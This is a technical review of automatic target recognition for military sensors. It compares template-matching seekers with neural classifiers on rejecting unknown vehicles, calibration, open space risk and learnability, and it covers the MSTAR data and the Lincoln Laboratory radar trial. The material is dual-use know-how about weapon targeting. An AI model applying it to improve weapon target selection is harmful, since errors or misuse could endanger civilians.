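# Open-set recognition and confidence calibration in neural target classifiers

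## How signature seekers and neural classifiers decide what they are looking at

Automatic target recognition is the use of computers to find and identify objects of military interest in sensor data, such as a tank in a radar image or a ship in a thermal image. The field dates from the 1970s. Image analysts use it when they have more pictures than they can inspect, and some guided weapons use it to pick out a target after launch. In both settings, the sensor will eventually capture something outside the designers' list of known objects, such as a farm machine, a civilian lorry or a new model of armoured vehicle. A system that can only choose from its list will misidentify it. It therefore matters whether the system can return "unknown" and whether its reported confidence matches how often it is right.

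Older guided weapons often carry a signature seeker, a sensor unit that compares its measurements with stored descriptions of target types and accepts only a close enough match. Research has largely moved to neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to tell types apart. These networks are usually closed-set classifiers, which must assign every input to one of their known types, the types in their training set. They have no label for any other type, called an unknown type.

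### What the sensors deliver

Most recognition systems work on images from an infrared camera, a television camera, a laser radar or a synthetic aperture radar, according to Dudgeon and Lacoss's 1993 introduction to the field, *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition*.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes of microwave pulses that an antenna sends out as it moves on an aircraft or satellite. The delay of each echo gives the distance to the object that reflected it. The Doppler shift, a change in frequency caused by the antenna's motion, separates objects that lie at the same distance but at different points along the antenna's path. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that SAR is attractive for military use because it works at night and in any weather, and because man-made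 metal structures dominate the image. Each pixel holds the energy and timing of an echo, but a classifier can drop the timing and use a grey image of echo strength, as *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains. This image looks little like a photograph. A truck may appear as a few bright points, where the walls and floor of its bed form corners that send the pulse straight back, next to a dark radar shadow.

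An infrared camera records heat radiation and needs no transmitter. Dudgeon and Lacoss note that a tank can be hotter or colder than the ground behind it, so it may appear brighter or darker than its background. Its outline differs between front and side, and changes when the turret turns or the gun barrel moves up or down. Radar images vary at least as much, depending on the viewing angle, the sensor, the roughness of the ground and the position of removable parts such as fuel tanks.

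Systems usually search in stages. Quick tests scan the whole scene and throw out most of it, then slower tests remove objects that do not look like vehicles. The classifier receives a small image of each remaining candidate, which radar engineers call a chip, and has to identify the object in it. Template matchers and neural networks can share all the earlier stages and differ only in this last one.

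### Matching against stored templates

Template matching scores an image by its difference from stored reference images. Let $x$ be a chip with $N$ pixels and $t$ a stored template. A common score is the mean squared error,

$$e(x,t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(x_k-t_k)^2,$$

which is zero for an exact copy and grows as the pixels disagree. Because a vehicle looks different from every side, the library holds many templates per type, and the matcher keeps the lowest error that each type achieves. It then finds the type with the lowest error of all. If that error is at or below a fixed limit, the matcher returns the name of the type; if not, it returns "unknown".

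*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a complete system of this kind. It served image analysts on the ground and did not steer weapons, but its designers published far more detail than makers of seekers do. The library held 72 templates for each of ten vehicle types, one for every five degrees around the vehicle. Because a chip may be slightly off centre, the matcher also tried shifts of up to 12 pixels in each direction. This gave 625 positions per template and 450,000 comparisons per chip in a full search. The team tested the "unknown" output with two confusers, which are objects that resemble the target types to the sensor but are not among them. These were a HMMWV light utility vehicle and an M35 truck. The number of confusers the system rejected depended heavily on how sharp the radar image was.

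Some matchers measure similarity instead of the difference that Novak's team measured. *Improving a Template-Based Classifier in a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, by Verbout, Irving and Hanes, describes a 1993 system that scales the chip and the template so that the squared pixel values of each sum to one. It slides one image over the other and takes the largest sum of pixel products, $\rho$, as the score. This correlation ranges from 0 to 1, and the system declares a target only if $\rho$ reaches a preset threshold. For images scaled this way, the summed squared difference equals $2-2\rho$, so setting a minimum correlation is equivalent to setting a maximum error.

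A strict limit can also reject the real target. Verbout and colleagues show three simulated radar images of one M48 tank, all from the same viewing direction but with different directions of radar flight. The images differ so much that a matcher that stores one could report no target when given another.

The same principle governed the weapons surveyed in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). According to the survey, recognition software had relied on pattern recognition since its invention in the 1970s, and a measured signature either matched a template in the library or did not. The criteria were mostly simple: often shape and height for tanks, speed or radio emissions for missiles, and sound for submarines. Norway's Naval Strike Missile was more elaborate. Its operators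 turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models, and the missile's seeker looks for the corresponding features. The survey also reports that false detections increased in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds.

Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that machine learning for target recognition had not left experimental research, partly because engineers could not be sure how a trained system would react to data unlike its training set. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the research from physical models of radar scattering to networks that learn their own features and, more recently, to foundation models, which are large networks trained on a broad collection of images before being adapted to a particular task. These results come from public image sets and do not show which software is used in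 weapons now in service.

### How a network turns scores into probabilities

A neural classifier compares the chip with no stored picture. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its output separates the training types. For each new chip the network then computes one score per known type, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and a formula named softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

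The probabilities $p_i$ are all positive and sum to one for any input. Because the denominator sums over only the known types, no probability is left for "none of these". The classifier returns the type with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Training reinforces the lack of an "unknown" option, because the usual objective, cross-entropy, favours a high probability for the correct known type on each training image, and no training image is labelled "unknown".

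The ratio of two softmax probabilities, $p_i/p_j=e^{z_i-z_j}$, depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same number to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. This means softmax discards the overall level of the scores, which a template matcher's limit tests.

Suppose a library holds three target types, A, B and C, and a chip's lowest errors against them are 40, 52 and 60. If the matcher's error limit is 25, all three errors exceed it, so the matcher returns "unknown".

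We can now apply softmax to the same errors. A low error should mean a high score, so we reverse the signs, then divide by 4 to bring the numbers into a convenient range. This gives scores of −10, −13 and −15. Relative to the best score, the three exponentials are 1, $e^{-3}\approx0.050$ and $e^{-5}\approx0.007$, which add up to about 1.057. Type A receives 1/1.057, or about 95%, type B just under 5%, and type C less than 1%. The table compares this chip with two others.

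| Lowest errors for A, B, C | Template rule with a limit of 25 | Softmax on the errors, negated and divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 52, 60 | unknown | A, 95% |
| 4, 16, 24 | A | A, 95% |
| 24, 25, 26 | A | A, 42% |

The chip with errors of 4, 16 and 24 is a near-perfect match for A. Softmax gives it the same 95% as the chip that resembles nothing in the library, because the gaps between the errors are the same. In the last row, the error of 24 passes the limit, so the plain template rule returns A without showing that B fits almost as well, while softmax reports a confidence of only 42%. A system that meets unfamiliar objects needs to know both whether the best type fits at all, which the limit tests, and how far that type is ahead of its rivals, which softmax measures.

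The 95% depends partly on the choice of divisor. Dividing the errors of 40, 52 and 60 by 20 instead of 4 gives type A about 52%. A real network also applies softmax to scores computed from learned features rather than to template errors, so this arithmetic doesn't fully explain why trained networks can be highly confident about unfamiliar objects.

### The threshold makes the difference

The contrast in the example comes from the decision rule and its threshold, not from templates being old or networks being new. Dudgeon and Lacoss describe recognition as picking the best match in a database, and Verbout and colleagues summarise a matcher for several types that assigns each image to the type with the highest correlation. A matcher that stops there is also closed-set and would call the 40/52/60 chip type A.

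An engineer can also give a network a rejection threshold, a score below which the system returns "unknown", but its effect depends on which score it applies to. If the system in the example must reach 90% softmax confidence before it names a type, the unfamiliar chip passes with 95%. A threshold of −6.25 on the raw score, which is the old limit of 25 negated and divided by 4, rejects the chip, whose raw score is −10.

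Work on rejecting unfamiliar inputs began with a simple baseline, the largest softmax probability, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) compares that baseline with a method that uses the raw scores. It also proposes a method that gives each known type a separate yes-or-no detector. The network first picks the nearest known type, and the detector for that type then accepts or rejects the chip. This is close to how a template limit works, but with a learned test instead of a pixel difference.

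A strict threshold rejects more unknown objects, but it also rejects known vehicles in an unusual state, such as a tank carrying fuel drums that the templates lack. Loosening it lets more unknown objects through. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on the consequences of a wrong identification.

### Terms for unfamiliar inputs and for confidence

An input can be unfamiliar because of a change of type, where the object is of a new kind, such as a truck model missing from the training set, or a change of conditions, where a known kind of object appears from another angle, with another sensor or against another background. The two call for different behaviour, since a system should ideally still name a known tank on unfamiliar ground.

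Open-set recognition means naming known types correctly and returning "unknown" for all others. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that differ from the training data, whether in type or in conditions, though usage varies. Yang and colleagues report that most OOD research concerns new types, and that flagging a change in conditions alone is controversial because many researchers would rather have the classifier handle it.

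False acceptance, in which an unknown type passes the threshold and receives a known type's name, is the error that matters most for a weapon. Researchers commonly measure it with a held-out class test, in which they remove some types from training and use them as the unknowns at test time. Safaei and colleagues, for instance, trained on five vehicle types and held out three others.

Many papers summarize such a test with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If three known vehicles score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the known vehicle scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

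The number does not depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how a classifier performs at the threshold used in practice. In this example, a threshold of 0.55 keeps all three known vehicles but also accepts one of the two unknown ones, a false acceptance rate of 50%. Some papers therefore also report the false acceptance rate at the threshold that keeps 95% of the known inputs, which is closer to what an operator would want to know.

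A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. For example, 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Formally, $P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c)=c$ for every confidence level $c$. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a single answer cannot confirm or refute it.

Calibration in this sense covers only known data, as Yang and colleagues point out, and this is a serious limitation. Any label that a closed-set classifier gives to an object of an unknown type is wrong. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on its known types, but a fifth of the inputs that receive 95% confidence belong to unknown types. Accuracy at that level is then 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, even though the classifier has not changed. Good calibration on known types therefore does not show that a classifier will handle unknown types well, and a classifier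 that rejects unknown types well may still be poorly calibrated on known ones.

### The public image sets

Armed forces keep most signature data secret, so published experiments use a few public collections. The most important is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of airborne radar images from a US military programme of the 1990s. Its standard test covers ten vehicle types, including the T72 tank, the BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle and the D7 bulldozer. Networks train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees (the angle of the radar beam below horizontal) and are tested on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, found that more than half of the studies in the field still use MSTAR.

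Networks now score about 99% on the standard MSTAR test, but that figure overstates how well they recognize vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image to zero in both training and testing, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground. The network still identified the correct type in 73.3% of cases, against 10% for guessing, so the ground evidently reveals the type. A held-out class test on MSTAR could have the same flaw, since a method might separate known from unknown vehicles by the ground around them.

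Shaya also used the set from Liu and colleagues to show how a closed-set network handles a gap in its library. In one experiment, the network trained on all 40 types at a depression angle of 15 degrees but on only 30 of them at 60 degrees. It was then tested on 60-degree images of the other ten types, which it had seen only at 15 degrees. It named 9.0% of these images correctly and labeled 89.5% as one of the 30 types it had trained on at 60 degrees. Shaya calls these identifications confident, but the experiments measured names and accuracy, not the network's stated confidence.

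SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) pairs real radar images, some of them from MSTAR, with simulated copies. The US Air Force Research Laboratory released it in 2019, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024). Researchers use it to test whether a network trained on simulations can recognise real vehicles, which matters to any army that cannot collect radar images of an opponent's equipment. Camus and colleagues count 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, across ten vehicle types, and warn that the set makes the task too easy. The views span only 10 to 80 degrees around the vehicle, which leaves out head-on and side-on views. The makers also matched their simulations to the actual vehicles more closely than anyone could for an unfamiliar enemy vehicle.

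Most open work on infrared uses a collection that the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC) distributes for the US Department of Defense. It contains imagery of people, foreign military vehicles and civilian vehicles that the US Army's night vision directorate gathered for developers of recognition software (Knight, *Infrared Imagery Datasets*, 2020). The vehicle part covers ten types at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres, in mid-wave infrared and visible light (*Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition*, 2023). It consists of 286 videos of 1,800 frames each, more than half a million frames in all, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the set is far less varied than its size suggests.

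## Why closed-set networks can be confident about unfamiliar objects

A closed-set network has to name a known type for every input, and trained networks often do so with high confidence even when the object fits none of the types. A network with ten types could instead assign about 10% to each, and a modest confidence threshold would then catch the error. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Its confidence averaged 80% on the house numbers, against 95% on new photographs of the ten kinds. A threshold that accepted 95% of the animal and vehicle photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

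### Open space risk

Any training set covers a tiny part of the images a sensor could deliver. Researchers call the rest, where the classifier has no examples to go on, open space. Scheirer and colleagues, who set out open-set recognition as a formal problem in 2013, proposed a measure of how much of this space a classifier labels as known. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection, give an adapted version. Let $f(x)=1$ if the system accepts an input $x$ as known and $f(x)=0$ if it rejects it, and let $p_U$ and $p_K$ be the probability densities of unknown and known inputs. The open space risk is then

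$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int f(x)\,p_U(x)\,dx}{\int f(x)\,p_U(x)\,dx+\int f(x)\,p_K(x)\,dx}.$$

The first integral is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts, and the second is the share of known inputs that it accepts. A closed-set classifier accepts everything, so its risk is 1/(1+1), or 50%. A system that accepts 95% of known inputs and 10% of unknown ones has a risk of 0.10/1.05, or 9.5%. A system could bring the risk to zero by accepting only exact copies of its training images, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy on the known types. The measure also depends on $p_U$, which the designer of a target classifier does not know.

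Template matching limits open space by accepting only images near a template. In a space with one axis per pixel, an error limit $L$ means that accepted images lie within a distance $\sqrt{NL}$ of a template, where $N$ is the number of pixels. A closed-set network instead divides the whole space among its types, so some of their regions are unbounded. Adding a threshold on the softmax probability shrinks these regions but may leave them unbounded. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), found that such a threshold improved open-set recognition somewhat, but concluded that it did not satisfy the formal definition of the problem.

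### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a threshold can fail badly for networks built with ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any image $x$, each ReLU unit is either on or off. For all images with the same on/off pattern, the network follows a single linear formula, in which the score of type $k$ is $v_k\cdot x+a_k$. A network has finitely many units and so finitely many patterns, which divide the space of images into finitely many flat-sided regions with one formula each.

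Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixels by a growing factor $\alpha$. The image moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one cannot enter it again, and after finitely many crossings it stays in one last region for good. There the score of type $k$ is $\alpha(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$, and the gap between the leading score and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Because softmax depends only on these gaps, the probability of the leading type $k$ approaches certainty:

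$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}p_k(\alpha x)=1.$$

The theorem holds for almost every starting image, on the mild condition that no two types share the same $v$ within a region.

Suppose the scores of three types grow by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 for each unit of $\alpha$, and all the offsets $a_k$ are zero. The leading type's probability is 39% at $\alpha=1$, 72% at $\alpha=10$ and 99% at $\alpha=50$, although the image has only become brighter. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, delays this rise but does not stop it. A confidence threshold does not help either, since these inputs pass it.

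Radial basis function networks lack this flaw. Their scores are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training images, and Hein and colleagues proved that they give nearly equal probabilities to all types once an input is far enough from all of those images. With ten types, each gets close to 10%. Like a template matcher, such a network scores an input by its closeness to stored examples.

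The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, but sensor images are bounded. A digital sensor has a maximum value it can record, and software usually rescales images to a fixed range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also notes that a bounded range rules out arbitrarily high confidence.

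Limiting pixels to their valid range does not rule out high confidence on unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues took random noise images and multiplied each one until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then clipped the pixels to the valid range. For each of the four networks they tested, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence.

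These images are extreme, because multiplying uniform noise by 28 and clipping the result to the valid pixel range turns about 96% of the pixels fully white. The experiment proves that limiting pixel values does not prevent high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it is weak evidence of how often a network is highly confident about a real unfamiliar vehicle, whose image would not be mostly white.

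In the same work, Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network to spread its probability evenly over the ten types whenever its input was noise or slightly altered noise. Average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible value. On CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs of other everyday objects, it stayed at 76%. The training reduced confidence on inputs far from the training data, but not on unfamiliar objects that look broadly like the training images. An unlisted vehicle on ordinary ground belongs to the second group.

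### Familiar features

The last layer of a network computes each type's score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that vary with patterns in the image. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that when a network's scores separate known from unknown objects, they do so because the unknown object lacks features learned for the known types, not because the network detects anything new. If so, an unfamiliar object with enough familiar features will score highly.

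In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tracked the overall strength of the features during training. The features of known and unknown objects were equally strong at first, but those of known objects then grew much stronger. The training objective explains this, because stronger features raise the winning score and so reduce the penalty on images that the network already gets right, while weaker features limit the penalty for mistakes on ambiguous images. Unknown objects tend to end up with weak features, as ambiguous ones do.

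Dietterich and Guyer studied individual features in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. On average, an image of a known class strongly activated about ten features, and an image of an unknown class about six. In a second experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph to find out which features depended on the object and which on the background. They then compared 857 images of unknown classes with the average for known ones. Features that normally indicate a known object accounted for nearly all the variation in the scores. In the image with the lowest score, the loss of these features took off 6.2 points, and unexpected activity in normally quiet features took off another 1.1. All other features together accounted for less than 0.2.

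This account predicts that the unknown objects hardest to reject will be those that share features with known types. A network trained on tanks has features for tracks, a turret and a long barrel, and a self-propelled howitzer has all three. Vaze and colleagues measured such an effect on aircraft. They trained a network on 50 aircraft variants and tested it on others, using the highest raw score to separate known from unknown. The AUROC was 91% for the variants least like the known ones and 82% for the more similar ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the confident confusion of a new category with a similar known one the "familiarity trap". Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Known Meets Unknown* that measuring distance to stored examples does not solve the problem, because an unknown object that overlaps with a known type is also close to that type's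 examples.

Hiding part of a known object can also make it look unknown, because it removes familiar features. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects but left the unknown ones sharp, the AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, close to guessing. A tank under a camouflage net may present the same difficulty. Dietterich and Guyer also warn that a familiar object next to a new one will keep the score high, and they suggest scoring each detected object separately, as target recognition systems already do when they cut a chip around each candidate. But a chip still contains ground, and Shaya found that a network can name most MSTAR vehicles from the surrounding ground alone, which suggests that an unknown vehicle could look familiar because it is on familiar ground.

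Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known types and its AUROC for unknown ones across several standard image sets. On one difficult set, better training and the use of raw scores instead of softmax probabilities raised the AUROC from a previously published 58% to 83%. The correlation was weaker, between 0.63 and 0.88, across networks of very different designs on a large photograph collection, and Vaze and colleagues noted that the trend is less clear at very high accuracy. The findings are therefore less promising for radar, where networks already score about 99% on the standard MSTAR test and have little accuracy left to gain.

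### What known types can teach about unknown ones

Even with better features, there might be a limit that no training method can overcome, because the training data contain no unknown objects. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues ask whether a method that sees only known types can, with enough examples, come as close as desired to the best available rule. They call a problem learnable if one method succeeds for every combination of known and unknown data that the problem allows. They count mistakes on both known and unknown inputs, weighted by how common each kind of input is.

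If every combination of known and unknown data is possible, the problem is not learnable for any useful family of rules, because a known and an unknown object can produce the same image. Suppose a tank and a lorry under tarpaulins give identical radar chips. The best rule rejects the chip if lorries are common where the classifier is used, and accepts it if they are rare. The training set contains only tanks, so the method cannot learn from it which case applies, and any rule it settles on will be wrong in one of the two.

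Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when no image could come from both a known and an unknown object. An image that falls in a gap between training images might show a known tank from an angle nobody photographed, or it might show a different vehicle, and a finite training set is consistent with both. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extended the theory to common evaluation metrics in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and again proved several impossibility theorems.

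Some restrictions do make the problem learnable. For standard fully connected networks with no overlap between known and unknown data, Fang and colleagues proved that a large enough network can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but the number of possible 128-by-128 chips with 256 grey levels has more than 39,000 digits, so the guarantee gives no practical assurance.

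A more useful restriction is a minimum distance $\tau$ between every known and every unknown image. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that a method can then succeed, although there may be no way to set an upper limit in advance on the number of examples it needs. Such a limit exists if the known data also fit within a region of fixed size. They obtained similar results without the minimum distance when the known and unknown data do not overlap and at least one of the two has a smoothly varying density. They also proved that the task is impossible when the only assumption is that the two do not overlap, even under their looser definition of success and with any kind of rule allowed.

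Their method accepts an input only if no unknown distribution that the assumptions allow could have produced it. If unknown objects must be at least a distance $\tau$ from known ones, the method accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training image and rejects the rest. This is template matching with an error limit of $\tau^2/N$, so the rule that older seekers use is provably sound in this setting. However, the proof requires the designer to know $\tau$ beforehand and every unknown object to keep that distance, and pictures of known vehicles cannot establish either.

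These results rule out an unconditional guarantee that a classifier rejects everything unknown, though a method without a guarantee may still work well on the objects it meets. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in all cases. A defensible claim has to be limited to specified unknown objects, such as those at least a given distance from the known types, or the particular vehicles in a test. Unknown types close to the known ones are the hardest to detect, both in theory and in experiments, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detecting them is feasible.

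### Why calibration does not carry over to unknown types

Two classifiers can be equally well calibrated on known types and still treat unknown objects in opposite ways. Suppose a classifier for ten types is perfectly calibrated on those types and gives 10% to each type whenever it sees a tractor, which is not one of the ten. A second classifier copies the first on every image of a known type but labels every other image type A with 99% confidence. The second is therefore also perfectly calibrated on known types, and no test on those types can tell the two apart. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the first rejects every tractor, while the second accepts every tractor as type A.

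A classifier can be perfectly calibrated without using the image. If ten types are equally common, a classifier that always gives each type 10% is right 10% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. It also gives known and unknown objects the same confidence, so its AUROC for telling them apart is 50%.

Vaze and colleagues argue for a looser link. Given unlimited data, the usual training objective reaches its minimum at perfect calibration, so they expect more accurate networks to be better calibrated and low confidence to be a better sign of an unknown object. The final step assumes that unknown objects receive low confidence, which the definition of calibration does not ensure. Their correlation is useful evidence that this often happened on sets of photographs, but it does not guarantee the same for radar or infrared. Dietterich's lecture course *Machine Learning Methods for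 Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021) accordingly places calibrated probabilities under "closed world" and the detection of new categories under "open world". How well target classifiers are calibrated on known types is a separate question that only measurements can answer.

Calibration could in principle cover unknown objects too, but it would then depend on the share of unknown objects. That share varies with where the system operates, and Fang and colleagues point out that training data on known types give no information about it. In *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) make the share an explicit parameter of their model, which estimates the chance that an accepted input is unknown. They also treat ranking decisions by risk and giving correct probabilities as separate goals.

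### When targets are rare

When unknown objects far outnumber targets, most acceptances can be wrong even if the classifier rejects most of the unknown objects. Suppose a sensor searches an area that holds 20 targets and 1,000 vehicles of unknown types. If its threshold accepts 95% of the targets and 10% of the unknown vehicles, it accepts 19 targets and 100 unknown vehicles, so 84% of its acceptances are wrong.

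In general, if a fraction $u$ of all vehicles are of unknown types, and the system accepts a share $F$ of these and a share $A$ of the targets, then

$$\text{wrong share of acceptances}=\frac{uF}{uF+(1-u)A}.$$

When $u$ is one half, this equals the open space risk, which was 9.5% for the same two rates. The increase to 84% comes entirely from the mix of vehicles. The next table keeps the 20 targets and 1,000 other vehicles and changes only the share of the others that the system accepts.

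| Other vehicles accepted | Right acceptances | Wrong acceptances | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 100 | 84% |
| 1% | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 1 | 5% |

For only one in ten acceptances to be wrong, the system could accept only about 0.2% of the other vehicles. Even a good AUROC can fall far short of this. If the scores of known and unknown vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, the original rates of accepting 95% of targets and 10% of other vehicles correspond to an AUROC of about 98%, far better than the 82% that Vaze and colleagues measured on similar aircraft. Under the same assumption, a system with an AUROC of 82% would have to accept about 63% of the other vehicles to keep 95% of the targets, giving about 630 wrong acceptances for every 19 right ones.

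The same calculation applies to template matchers, because it uses only the two acceptance rates and the mix of vehicles. A template matcher that accepts 10% of other vehicles is also wrong in 84% of its acceptances in this area. Its bounded acceptance regions help only if they lower that 10% rate.

The wrong acceptances need not be spread evenly either. If a tenth of the other vehicles are one model of lorry that resembles a target, a system might accept all of those lorries and reject everything else. Its average false acceptance rate would still be 10%, but on a road used mainly by that model, it would accept almost every vehicle as a target.

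## How well template matching rejected unfamiliar vehicles in radar trials

Template matching accepts an image only if it is close enough to a stored template, but a vehicle outside the library can still pass. How often this happens depends on the vehicle, the sensor and the acceptance threshold, and engineers measure it by testing the matcher on vehicles missing from its library. Novak and colleagues did this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and their 1997 article lists every misidentification and rejection.

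### The Lincoln Laboratory trial

In the autumn of 1995, an airborne radar recorded eighteen military vehicles from every side at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. Novak's team used ten of them, each of a different type, to build the library of 72 templates per type, and tested with the other eight. Six of the test vehicles were further examples of the BMP2 and M2 infantry fighting vehicles and the T72 tank, all types in the library. One of these T72s had fuel drums on its rear, and another lacked the side skirts of the T72 used for the templates. The remaining two, an HMMWV and an M35 truck, served as the confusers.

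The team ran the test at three resolutions, where resolution is the size of the smallest patch of ground that the radar can separate from its neighbours. A tank seven metres long spans about 23 such patches at 0.3 m, but only seven at 1.0 m. The team also sharpened the finest and coarsest images with high-definition vector imaging, which roughly halved the patch size, and built new templates from the results. The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts in the article.

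| Image resolution | Confuser images rejected (of 499) | HMMWV rejected (of 244) | M35 rejected (of 255) | Known vehicles named correctly | Known vehicles called "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m, sharpened | 471 (94%) | 223 | 248 | 97% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 m | 438 (88%) | 187 | 251 | 96% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 m | 303 (61%) | 61 | 242 | 92% | 3.3% |
| 1.0 m, sharpened | 323 (65%) | 93 | 230 | 76% | 6.9% |
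| 1.0 m | 197 (39%) | 22 | 175 | 47% | 5.5% |

At 0.3 m resolution, the matcher accepted 61 of the 499 confuser images, 57 of which showed the HMMWV. At 0.5 m, it named 92% of the known vehicles correctly but accepted three quarters of the HMMWV images as one of its ten targets. Tests on the known vehicles alone would have shown a small loss between the two resolutions, but not the much larger drop in rejection.

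At every resolution, with or without sharpening, the template matcher misidentified about two thirds of the accepted HMMWV images as M113 armoured personnel carriers. The two vehicles' similar length may be part of the reason. Such a consistent error is worse in practice than errors spread across several vehicle types, because a second look at the same resolution is likely to repeat it.

At 1.0 m resolution, the matcher accepted more confuser images than it rejected and correctly identified fewer than half of the known vehicles. The system needed to work at this resolution because it was the setting for searching large areas. The planned Global Hawk drone was to image 140,000 square kilometres a day at 1.0 m. Image analysts could then send the sensor back for a 0.3 m image of anything suspicious, but a weapon already in flight may not be able to get a second image.

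### Missing a variant or accepting a confuser

The matcher also returned "unknown" for some images of known vehicles. At 0.3 m, it rejected 39 of the 255 images of the T72 with fuel drums, or 15%. It rejected only 16 of the 1,272 images of the other five known vehicles. Four of those 16 were of the T72 without skirts, so removing the skirts caused far fewer rejections than adding the drums.

Raising the error limit would catch more images of the tank with drums but also let through more of the HMMWV. Novak's team published one setting for each resolution, so the tables do not show the size of either increase. Devore and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Target-centered models and information-theoretic segmentation for automatic target recognition*, built statistical models of each target's reflections from public radar images and did report how performance changed as they moved the threshold for rejecting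 confusers.

Another remedy is to add templates of a T72 with drums. The limit stays the same, and the matcher accepts additional images only if they are close to images of such a tank, but the number of templates grows quickly. If a vehicle has five features that can each be present or absent, such as drums or skirts, there are 32 combinations, and 72 templates for each makes 2,304 for a single type. Each added template also gives a confuser another chance to match by accident.

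At 0.3 m resolution, sharpening the images helped the matcher reject more confuser images and fewer images of the tank with drums, 23 instead of 39. At 1.0 m, sharpening increased the number of confusers rejected from 197 to 323, but the matcher also called more known vehicles "unknown", 6.9% instead of 5.5%.

A version of the matcher that ran about thirty times faster had a similar tradeoff. It first used a coarse comparison to pick the five most likely vehicle types and estimate the direction the vehicle faced, then searched only the sharpened templates for those types and that direction. In a smaller test, it rejected 269 of 390 confuser images (69%, against 65% for the full search) but returned "unknown" for 11% of the known vehicles instead of 7%. Searching fewer templates gives a confuser fewer chances to match by accident, but it can also miss the template that would have fitted a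 known vehicle.

Novak and colleagues also tested the whole processing chain on 30 square kilometres of countryside and buildings. The detector flagged 905 objects that were not targets, a filter based on size and shape removed 875 of them, and the matcher removed all but three of the remaining 30. The chain still detected 80% of the target images. At that rate of one false alarm per ten square kilometres, searching 140,000 square kilometres a day would produce 14,000 false alarms daily.

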